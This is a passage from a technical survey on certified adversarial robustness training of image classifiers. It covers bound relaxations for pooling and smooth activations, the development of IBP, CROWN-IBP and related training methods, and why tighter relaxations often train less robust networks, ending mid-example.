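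A better direct rule is also possible. The example's constant upper bound of 3 is higher than necessary when b is small. It can be replaced with max(a, b) ≤ (b + 3)/2, which holds for all allowed a and b, and whose right side never exceeds 3 and drops to 2 at b = 1. With this bound, CROWN gets both [1, 3] for the maximum and [0, 1] for max(a, b) − b. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, derive the tightest linear bounds of this kind for a single max-pooling neuron. Their verifier, Ti-Lin, certified radii up to 254% larger than those of earlier tools on networks with max pooling. MaxLin, the verifier that Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, certified radii up to 49% larger than Ti-Lin's and up to 62% larger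 than DeepPoly's. Both papers use their bounds only to verify trained networks, not to train them.

### Average pooling, and what trained networks use

Average pooling is a linear layer whose weights are all 1/n for a window of n values, so zonotopes and CROWN treat it exactly. Interval arithmetic averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which loses the dependence between inputs. For example, the average of x and −x is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] the interval rule gives [−1, 1]. If the pooling layer directly follows a convolution, with no ReLU between them, multiplying the two into one linear layer before computing the bounds removes this error.

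*SHIELD* recommends average pooling for interval-based training on the grounds that its bounds are often tighter and more stable, but gives no comparison to support this. Either average or max pooling can give the tighter bounds, depending on the inputs. The interval for an average is as wide as the mean of the input widths, while the interval for a maximum is no wider than the widest input. Inputs in [0, 4] and [0, 0] give a width of 2 for the average and 4 for the maximum. Inputs in [0, 4] and [3, 3.5] give 2.25 for the average and 1 for the maximum, because the maximum must lie between 3 and 4. When all inputs have equally wide intervals, the two widths are the same.

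No study seems to have compared the certified accuracy of the same network trained with max pooling, average pooling and no pooling. CNN7, the usual benchmark network, has no pooling layers, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also defines a network without them.

PaRoT, the training framework of Ayers and colleagues, supports training with max pooling using intervals and, for 2 × 2 windows, hybrid zonotopes. However, none of the six network designs they benchmarked contains a pooling layer. Three of them instead shrink the image with strided convolutions, which move their window two pixels at a time and need no new relaxation rule because they are linear.

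### Sigmoid, tanh and other increasing activations

*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) gives the interval rule [σ(l), σ(u)] for any activation σ that never decreases. The ReLU rule is a special case. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. On [−2, 2], the rule gives the sigmoid's exact range, [0.119, 0.881]. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(v) = 2 sigmoid(2v) − 1, so rules for one carry over to the other.

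Linear bounds take more care because the sigmoid bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. CROWN in its DeepPoly version uses two kinds of line:

- **Chord.** If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the curve bends only one way there. The straight line between its end points is then a valid bound, from below for positive inputs and from above for negative ones.
- **Tangent slope.** Every other bound starts from an end point of the curve and uses the smaller of the two slopes that the curve has at l and u. The sigmoid is at least this steep everywhere in between, so a line from the left end stays below it and a line from the right end stays above it.

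On [−2, 2] both bounds are of the tangent-slope kind. The sigmoid has slope 0.105 at either end, which gives

0.119 + 0.105(v + 2) ≤ sigmoid(v) ≤ 0.881 + 0.105(v − 2).

The vertical gap between these lines is 0.34, compared with 0.76 for the interval box.

Zonotopes do better on this measure. The chord between the curve's ends has slope 0.190. Ayers and colleagues solve a quadratic equation in e⁻ᵛ to find the two points where the sigmoid has that slope, and draw parallel lines through them. The points are v = ±1.07, where the curve is 0.041 away from the chord, so the gap between the lines is 0.08, about a quarter of the gap between the tangent-slope lines. However, the upper line rises above the curve's highest point and the lower line falls below its lowest, so the output's range grows to [0.078, 0.922]. DeepZ's ReLU relaxation also accepts a wider range in exchange for a smaller gap.

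Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, prove that this kind of loss is avoidable, because CROWN with suitable bounding lines is never looser than intervals for increasing activations. For an unstable ReLU, the suitable lower line is h ≥ 0, whereas CROWN's usual rule sometimes picks h ≥ v. The tangent-slope lines for the sigmoid also stay inside the interval box, unlike the zonotope's parallel lines.

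Smooth activations also require more computation. A ReLU adds a new error term to a zonotope only if it is unstable. The sigmoid has no linear piece, so each sigmoid neuron adds one whatever its bounds are, as Lemesle and colleagues point out.

Verifiers have supported activations other than ReLU since at least 2018, when DeepZ, by Singh and colleagues, handled sigmoid and tanh. Ti-Lin's newer linear bounds for S-shaped activations raised certified radii by up to 64% on convolutional networks with sigmoid, tanh or arctan. In training, PaRoT supports the sigmoid with both intervals and hybrid zonotopes, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP can support general activations in much the same way as ReLU. Recent benchmark results, however, are for ReLU networks. De Palma limits claims of improved accuracy to them, as do Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified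 Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

### Activations that dip

GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in newer networks, look roughly like a ReLU but dip below zero before they rise. SiLU, defined as v · sigmoid(v), has a minimum of about −0.278 at v = −1.28. GELU has a shallower dip, to about −0.170 at v = −0.75.

Using the values of a non-monotonic activation at the two ends of an interval as its bounds is unsound. On [−3, 0], SiLU is −0.142 at the left end and 0 at the right, but it dips to −0.278 in between. A correct rule checks whether the interval contains the point where SiLU reaches this minimum. If it does, the lower bound is −0.278 and the upper bound is the larger end value. These bounds are exact for a single neuron.

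Software can instead bound SiLU using operations it already supports, by bounding v and sigmoid(v) separately and multiplying the intervals. The resulting bound is sound but can be very loose. On [−3, 0] the sigmoid lies in [0.047, 0.5], and the product is [−1.5, 0], more than five times as wide as the true range. The multiplication treats v and sigmoid(v) as independent, so it pairs v = −3 with a sigmoid value that occurs only at v = 0.

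Linear bounds can be built with any slope μ from the smallest and largest values of σ(v) − μv on the interval, which occur at the end points or where the curve has slope μ. Adding each value to μv gives two parallel lines that enclose the curve, whether or not the activation is increasing. For SiLU on [−3, 0], setting μ to the chord's slope of 0.047 gives lines with a vertical gap of 0.22.

General-purpose bounding libraries make it possible to train through functions such as GELU and SiLU. *Adaptive Certified Training* uses one called auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for general computational graphs, not just stacks of layers. But these two activations seem to have no certified-training results on the standard benchmarks, so it is unknown whether they would help or hurt there.

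### Activations designed to suit the bounds

The activations discussed so far were designed for ordinary training, and their relaxations had to be fitted to them. Some researchers have instead designed activations that are easier to bound.

Lyu and colleagues found that training with IBP or CROWN-IBP leaves most ReLUs dead, meaning that they output zero for every allowed input. They suspected that this limits what the network can represent, so they replaced ReLU with a parameterised ramp called ParamRamp. A ramp is flat, then rises, then is flat again. The simplest example is min(max(0, v), r), with an adjustable height r.

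The upper flat part of the ramp can tighten interval bounds. Suppose that v lies in [−3, −1] for images of one class and in [1, 3] for images of another. A ReLU removes uncertainty only where it outputs 0, so its output is exactly 0 for the first class but the whole interval [1, 3] for the second, and that uncertainty propagates to later layers. A ramp of height 1 outputs exactly 0 for the first class and exactly 1 for the second, which separates the classes without passing on any uncertainty.

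Lyu and colleagues trained networks with the ParamRamp activation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and reported the best certified accuracy at the time on all three. The paper also introduced a new verification method, linear bound propagation, which gives tighter bounds than intervals on networks trained with IBP. Because the results combine both changes, they are weaker evidence for ParamRamp than a comparison that changed only the activation.

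DeepBern-Nets, a design by Khedr and Shoukry, give neurons a learned polynomial as their activation. Polynomials usually make deep networks unstable in training, because gradients explode as the degree increases. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) describes how these networks write the polynomial in Bernstein form on a fixed interval [l, u]:

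P(v) = c₀b₀(v) + c₁b₁(v) + … + cₙbₙ(v), where bₖ(v) = C(n, k)(v − l)ᵏ(u − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ/(u − l)ⁿ.

Here C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, and training adjusts the coefficients cₖ. On the interval, the functions bₖ are never negative and add up to 1, so P(v) is a weighted average of the coefficients. The smallest and largest coefficients are therefore sound bounds on the output, so there is no need to search for minima even if the polynomial rises and falls several times.

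These bounds need not be tight. The function v² on [−1, 1] has coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which give the bounds [−1, 1] instead of the true range [0, 1]. The coefficients depend on the interval, so an analysis can recompute them when v is known to lie in a smaller interval. On [0, 1] they are 0, 0 and 1, and the bounds are exact.

*RampoNN* (2025) computes the reachable outputs of DeepBern-Nets as part of a search for vulnerabilities in physical control systems. *BernBRS* (2026) trains DeepBern-Nets as image classifiers, with a separate degree-9 polynomial on [−5, 5] for each hidden neuron. The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on interval bounds. Polynomials can grow quickly outside their interval, so a penalty discourages inputs to the activation from leaving [−5, 5], and an initial rescaling gives those inputs a standard deviation of 1.5.

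The radius in this training starts at a tenth of the target. After each epoch (one pass over the training data), it grows by a quarter if certified accuracy is at least 80% and shrinks by a fifth otherwise. The procedure measures certified accuracy on 2,000 test images and picks the final network from the eligible epochs by test accuracy. Accuracy on the same test set is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, which makes these networks hard to compare with others.

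### Neurons that need no relaxation

A network can also be built to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. The correct logit can then fall by at most ε, and any other logit can rise by at most ε. If the correct logit leads every other by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore robust to these changes, and one ordinary forward pass is enough to check this.

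The obvious way to build such a network is to restrict each linear layer so that the absolute weights into every neuron sum to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) proved that this restriction can severely limit the certified radius when the activations act on one neuron at a time. The result covers non-constant logical functions of d binary inputs whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, such as AND and OR. For each of these functions, there is a dataset on which no network of this kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although some 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies 1/2. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006. The result does not apply to CNN7 and similar networks, whose weights are not restricted this way.

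The same paper traces the difficulty to order statistics, such as the largest or third-largest of a set of inputs. These functions are 1-Lipschitz, but the restricted networks cannot approximate them well, however large the networks are. For d inputs between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). When d is large, this is close to the error of 1/2 from always outputting 1/2.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids the problem by computing a maximum directly. It replaces the usual weighted sum with the largest difference between its inputs and its weights:

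h = max |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b, taken over all inputs j.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron with inputs xⱼ, weights wⱼ and bias b outputs h = maxⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b. If every xⱼ changes by at most ε, h also changes by at most ε, and the same bound holds across any number of layers. Max pooling is a special case, because if no input is below −C, setting every weight and the bias to −C makes h equal to the largest input. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that two layers of these neurons can represent every order statistic on a bounded region, and every Boolean function.

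SortNet uses all the order statistics instead of only the largest. Each neuron sorts its values from largest to smallest and adds them with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from one to the next. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, which gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so training uses a random estimate of the sum that is correct on average. The estimate keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and takes the largest one kept. The result is the largest value overall with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on, and these probabilities equal the weights in the sum.

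Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that SortNet certified more images than earlier Lipschitz networks across several datasets and radii. Training SortNet takes about as much computation as training an ordinary network, because it does not require propagating bounds. On a variant of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, SortNet beat the best earlier certified result with 22 times less training time. SortNet replaces both the linear layers and the activations, so replacing one kind of layer is not enough to convert an existing ReLU network.

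## How does a relaxation become a training loss?

Gradient descent minimizes a single number, but a relaxation produces a set of bounds. Certified training therefore bounds the logit differences, forms the worst logits that these bounds allow, and computes the cross-entropy loss on those logits. It then differentiates this loss through the whole bound computation. Between 2017 and 2021, most of the work went into making this procedure fast and stable, because an untrained network's bounds can be too loose to guide training.

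### From bounds to a gradient

Suppose that a classifier has the classes A, B and C, and that the image belongs to A. A relaxation has bounded the last two hidden neurons by 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1. The last layer computes the logits

A = 2h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ + h₂ and C = h₂.

Bounding each logit separately puts A in [2, 7], B in [1, 4] and C in [0, 1]. The worst combination for A, the correct class, is A = 2, B = 4 and C = 1, so it seems that B can exceed A. But A is 2 only when h₁ = 1, and B is 4 only when h₁ = 3, so these values can't occur together. Subtracting the logits first and then bounding the differences avoids this. A − B is h₁, which is at least 1, and A − C is 2h₁, which is at least 2, so A is always the largest logit.

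Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so we can set the correct logit to 0 and each wrong logit to minus the bound on its difference. The worst-case logits here are 0, −1 and −2, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.41. Bounding the logits separately would give a loss of 2.17 for the same network.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. Raising A's weight on h₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises both difference bounds by 0.1, because h₁ is at least 1, and the loss falls to 0.38. Raising the lower bound on h₁ would also reduce the loss, so the gradient flows back through the computation of that bound to all the earlier layers. At each ReLU, it passes through the upper bound max(0, u) only if u is positive, and through the lower bound max(0, l) only if l is positive, so a ReLU that is off for every allowed input passes no gradient.

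Computing interval bounds takes only multiplications, additions, absolute values and maxima, which standard software can differentiate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe interval training as ordinary training of a larger network. The larger network takes two copies of the image, one with every pixel lowered by ε and one with every pixel raised by ε, and outputs the bounds on the logit differences. If it classifies an image correctly, the original network is provably robust on that image.

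### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep networks on a bound derived from the triangle relaxation. Solving the triangle's linear programs exactly is far too slow for training, but every minimisation linear program has a dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. Training can therefore use a dual solution that is easy to compute, even if it isn't the best one.

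Wong and Kolter proved that the dual has the form of a backward network, much like the one that computes gradients. It starts from the logit difference, multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer, and applies an adjustable slope between 0 and 1 at each unstable ReLU. They fixed this slope at u/(u − l), which gives the same bounds as DeepZ. A single backward pass then bounds a logit difference, but the method must first bound the hidden neurons in the same way, layer by layer.

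With this method, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional MNIST network with a certified accuracy above 94.2% at ε = 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues developed a method based on semidefinite programming at the same time. It guaranteed 65% accuracy but could handle only fully connected networks with two layers. On networks that small, Wong and Kolter's dual bound gave higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

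In 2018, Wong and colleagues made the method faster by estimating parts of the bound with random projections. On CIFAR-10 they reached a certified accuracy of 53.89% at ε = 2/255 and 21.78% at ε = 8/255.

### DiffAI: training on abstract shapes

Also in 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev brought abstract interpretation into training with DiffAI. It passes a box or a hybrid zonotope through the network and differentiates a loss on the output shape. The loss used the softplus function, log(1 + eᵛ), instead of cross-entropy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that boxes allowed training on much larger networks than the semidefinite method could handle.

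DiffAI certified 96.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and 52.2% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, according to figures that Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected. Gowal and colleagues found that DiffAI normalised its images differently, which changed the effective radius, so these numbers are hard to compare with others.

In 2019, Mirman, Singh and Vechev extended the approach to residual networks, in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output. A zonotope's shared error terms can tighten the bounds on this sum. If h lies in [−1, 1] and the layer computes −h/2, the sum is h/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Intervals give [−1.5, 1.5], but a zonotope gives the exact range. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the extended method reached 23.2% certified accuracy and 40.2% clean accuracy.

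### IBP and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that plain intervals could outperform these methods on most benchmarks if the training procedure suited them. Their loss mixes the ordinary loss with the loss on interval bounds:

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on interval bounds).

In the three-class example, suppose the unperturbed image has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. The logit differences are then 2 and 4, and the clean loss is 0.14. With κ = 1/2, the combined loss is halfway between 0.14 and 0.41, or about 0.28.

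Training starts at κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to 1/2 or 0. A higher final κ favours clean accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with their method, CROWN-IBP. Lowering κ from 1 to 1/2 gave 54.53% clean and 30.45% certified accuracy. Setting κ to 0 throughout gave 45.98% clean and 33.06% certified accuracy.

The radius ε starts at 0, where the interval bounds equal the logits and the two losses coincide, and grows slowly to its target. At a small radius the bounds are tight enough to guide training, and the weights can adapt before the radius grows further. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule essential. Without it, none of their MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the accuracy of a network that predicts "1" for every image. Such a network has perfectly tight bounds because its output doesn't depend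 on its input. Its loss can be as low as about log 10, or 2.3, far below the loss that very loose bounds produce, so training can easily get stuck there.

On CIFAR-10, the schedule had 5,000 steps of ordinary training, 50,000 steps with a growing ε and 45,000 steps at the full radius. The final training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. On MNIST, networks tested at ε = 0.3 were trained at ε = 0.4. A larger training radius can reduce the overfitting that Zhang, Chen and colleagues observed at small radii. For one of their MNIST networks, trained and tested at ε = 0.1, certification failed on 0.01% of the training images and 5.63% of the test images.

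Gowal and colleagues also tested the other parts of their method on MNIST at ε = 0.4. For their smallest network, the median certified accuracy was 69.91% with the ε schedule and a softplus loss. Directly bounding logit differences raised it to 73.79%, and then replacing softplus with cross-entropy raised it to 75.06%. For their largest network, directly bounding the differences added only 0.06 percentage points when the loss was already cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better able to adapt their weights to the bounds.

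*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the 2019 conference version of this work by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, reports a certified accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best earlier result it lists is 21.78%, from Wong and colleagues. Papers from this period usually report verified error, the share of images without a certificate, which fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 80.68% to 91.95%. Interval training also produced the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.13% at ε = 1/255, compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, however, IBP's 50.02% was below Wong and colleagues' 53.89%.

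The headline CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8/255 required an adversarial training loss as well as interval training, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues learned from Gowal's team. Without the adversarial loss, certified accuracy was 27.09%, so interval training alone accounts for only about half of the improvement. Dvijotham and colleagues had already reached 26.67% with a different method, at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

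IBP's advantage in speed is clearer. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD training. Wong and colleagues' method took two minutes, even with random projections.

### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds at the start

Even with these schedules, interval training sometimes failed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. The median certified accuracy with IBP was 24.41%, but the worst network reached only 2.07%. They attributed such failures to the loose bounds early in training, and their CROWN-IBP method uses tighter ones at that stage. For each logit difference, it takes a weighted average of two lower bounds:

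bound = β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (interval bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. If the CROWN-IBP bound is −1 and the interval bound is −3, giving the CROWN-IBP bound a weight of β = 0.75 yields −1.5. β falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows, so training ends with interval bounds alone. By then the network has adapted to intervals, and the two bounds are almost equal. With the same eight network designs and κ schedule, CROWN-IBP's worst result was 23.34%.

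For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where linear relaxations had done better than intervals, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout. Certified accuracy reached 53.97%, just above Wong and colleagues' result. At ε = 8/255, the usual schedule gave 33.06%, compared with 29.19% for the best IBP network of the same design they trained without an adversarial loss.

In the reported tests, CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. The slowdown is smaller than the number of classes might suggest, partly because training stops computing the CROWN-IBP bound once β reaches 0. On a small four-layer MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' method was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory. On a larger MNIST network, training took about 17 minutes in total with IBP, 1 hour with CROWN-IBP and 45 hours with Wong and colleagues' method.

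### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients per class, which becomes computationally demanding on a dataset like TinyImageNet, with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of classes in 2020 with loss fusion, a technique they introduced with the auto_LiRPA library. Loss fusion treats the loss as the network's final layer and bounds it directly, so the backward pass carries a single row.

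The difficult part of cross-entropy is the sum of the terms exp(−zᵢ), where zᵢ is the correct logit minus a wrong one. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line joining two of its points lies above the curve between them. Replacing each term with such a line turns the sum into one linear function of the logits, and one back-substitution then bounds the sum.

Loss fusion can also tighten the bound. If the two differences are z₁ = 1 + x and z₂ = 1 − x, with x in [−1, 1], each can fall to 0. Bounding them separately therefore gives a loss bound of log 3, or 1.10, although they can't both be 0 for the same x. The linear upper bounds on exp(−z₁) and exp(−z₂) have opposite slopes in x and add up to a constant, 1.135. The fused bound is therefore log(1 + 1.135), or 0.76, which is the exact maximum of the loss.

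However, loss fusion can reduce certified accuracy. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs. They certified 31.98% of images without fusion and 23.89% with it. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, narrowed the gap: they certified 33.07% without fusion and 31.2% with it. They found that loss fusion usually needs a longer training schedule to do well.

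### Stopping the bounds from exploding

Long schedules had made certified training expensive even when each step was fast. IBP and CROWN-IBP used up to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the initial weights. If a neuron has n inputs, the expected width of its interval is n times the average absolute weight times the average input width. The ReLU after it halves the width on average at the start of training. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by

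gain = (n/2) · (average absolute weight).

Standard initialisation methods draw weights with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. This keeps ordinary signals stable because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths never cancel, because each is multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Under the common Xavier initialisation, a layer's gain (the factor by which it widens the intervals) is √n/4, which is 6 for 576 inputs per neuron and about 45 for 32,768. Five layers with a gain of 6 would widen the bounds almost 8,000 times.

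Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the expected gain exactly 1. But such small weights also shrink the variation in the network's outputs, which can slow learning early on, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary.

Interval training tends to produce dead ReLUs, because an output fixed at 0 adds no looseness. Shi and colleagues' second change counteracts this with batch normalisation, which shifts each neuron's inputs to an average of zero and scales them to a standard spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Earlier networks had batch normalisation in some layers or none, while they put it after every layer except the last. With their other changes in place, this lowered the share of dead ReLUs from 90.57% to 75.90%.

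They also add two penalties to the loss while ε grows. The first penalizes a layer whose average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. The second penalizes a layer whose active and inactive neurons contribute too unequally to its mean and variance. Both fade to zero as ε reaches its target. The table shows how each change affected CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs.

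| Training setup | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| Full normalisation and new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| Full normalisation and both penalties | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All changes together | 48.28 | 34.42 |

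Full batch normalisation made the largest difference. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties and slightly reduced accuracy without them. Shi and colleagues found it more useful in deeper networks, where the widths can grow over more layers.

### Accuracy and total training time

The next table compares total training time in hours on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each time is for a single GPU of the same model. The networks differ slightly, and the accuracies for the 3,200-epoch runs come from training on a different kind of chip.

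| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3,200 | 45 | 41.57 | 29.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 101 | 45.98 | 33.06 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| IBP with full batch normalisation | 160 | 2.4 | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| Shi and colleagues' full method | 160 | 2.6 | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Plain IBP with batch normalisation after every hidden layer came within 0.1 percentage points of the original CROWN-IBP result in about a fortieth of the time. Better normalisation closed most of the gap without CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds, so those bounds alone cannot explain its earlier lead over IBP.

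## Does a tighter relaxation train a more robust network?

A tighter relaxation usually does not train a more robust network, at least at large perturbation radii. Gowal and colleagues and several later groups found that interval bounds, the loosest relaxation in common use, often trained the best networks. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation generally makes it possible to prove more about a given network, so training on one should produce higher certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training and compared five relaxations to find its cause.

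### Five relaxations on four datasets

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The radius was 0.3 for the greyscale datasets and 8/255 for the colour ones. The dense network had five layers, and the convolutional networks had three, or four on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. CROWN-IBP (R) again refers only to the relaxation, not the training method.

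| Relaxation | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Hybrid box | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

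Interval training came first in five of the six columns. CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 percentage points on the dense FashionMNIST network, but that lead is within the noise, because interval training averaged 41.5% there over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The interval win on the dense MNIST network is also less certain, because 74.0% was the best of ten seeds and the average was 70.7%, almost the same as the single CROWN-IBP (R) run. The win on the convolutional MNIST network is much firmer. Interval training averaged 86.1% there (standard deviation 0.6), more than ten points above CROWN-IBP (R), DeepZ and CROWN.

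Training schedules also differed on the colour datasets. On CIFAR-10, intervals and CROWN-IBP (R) had 3,200 epochs, while the hybrid box and DeepZ had 240 and used random projections to estimate their bounds. On SVHN, the first two had 2,200 epochs and the other two had 100, although Jovanović and colleagues report that longer training did not help the relaxations on the short schedule. MNIST gives the fairest comparison because every relaxation had 200 epochs and its own tuned settings.

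At smaller radii the paradox mostly disappears. On the dense MNIST network at ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5%, CROWN 91.6% and intervals 89.5%. On the convolutional network, the three were within half a point of each other. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ still led on the dense network, by 85.1% to 82.4%, but intervals led on the convolutional one.

Certifying a network with the relaxation used to train it could underestimate its robustness. CROWN, for example, raised the certified accuracy of the DeepZ-trained convolutional MNIST network from 69.8% to 74.0%. But adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on certified accuracy, and for the CROWN-trained version of this network it was 84.3%, so no verifier could reach the 86.8% certified with intervals on the interval-trained version. For the DeepZ-trained version it was 87.0%, which does not rule out a verifier reaching 86.8%.

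Balauca and colleagues settled the doubt for some of the relaxations by certifying small convolutional networks with the complete verifier MN-BaB. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.2% with interval training, 70.6% with CROWN-IBP, 66.7% with CROWN and 57.9% with the hybrid box. Adversarial accuracy was within 0.1 points of certified accuracy in all four cases, so the networks trained on tighter relaxations were actually less robust.

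### What a perfect optimiser would find

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a tighter relaxation should never hurt if training always finds the best weights. Write C(θ, r) for the share of images that relaxation r certifies on a network with weights θ. Suppose that r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, so that it certifies every image that r₂ certifies, whatever the weights are. Then

max C(θ, r₁) ≥ max C(θ, r₂),

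where each maximum runs over all possible weights. To see why, take the best weights for r₂. On those same weights r₁ certifies at least as many images, and the best weights for r₁ can only improve on that.

The hybrid box is strictly tighter than intervals, so the theorem applies to this pair. On the interval-trained convolutional MNIST network, the hybrid box also certifies 86.8% of the images. Weights with that score therefore exist, but training on the hybrid box reached only 83.7%. On the dense network it reached only 57.0%, although weights that score 74.0% exist. These shortfalls must come from the training process, not the relaxation itself.

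The argument is weaker for the other relaxations, because none of them is guaranteed to be always tighter or always looser than intervals. Neither DeepZ nor CROWN certifies even half of the images on the interval-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.3, so that network's weights are not proof that training with DeepZ or CROWN missed better ones. The optimiser may be at fault there too, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

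### Jumps in the bounds

Gradient descent relies on a small step changing the loss by roughly the amount that the gradient predicts. Jovanović and colleagues point out that some relaxations violate this, because their bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Balauca and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a single adjustable parameter w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1].

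For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input v lies in [w − 1, w + 1], so the ReLU is unstable. If w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the lower bound h ≥ 0, which gives y ≥ 1. If w > 0, it uses h ≥ v, which gives y ≥ w. The lower bound on y drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0, while the true minimum of y stays at 1.

DeepZ uses the slope λ = (w + 1)/2 for its lower line, so its bound on y is 1 + λ(w − 1) = (w² + 1)/2, which has no jump.

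| Lower bound on y | w = −0.5 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (exact here) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepZ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.625 | 1 |

Suppose that training with CROWN has reached w = 0.1 and needs a higher bound. The gradient points towards larger w, and w would have to grow by 0.9 to raise the bound to 1. Reducing w by 0.1 would have the same effect, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. If training instead lowers w to reduce the bound, the bound falls steadily towards 0 and then jumps to 1. The gradient is zero there, so it can't guide training back to a smaller bound.

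The hybrid box jumps at a different point, when an unstable ReLU becomes stable. Consider

y = ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w),

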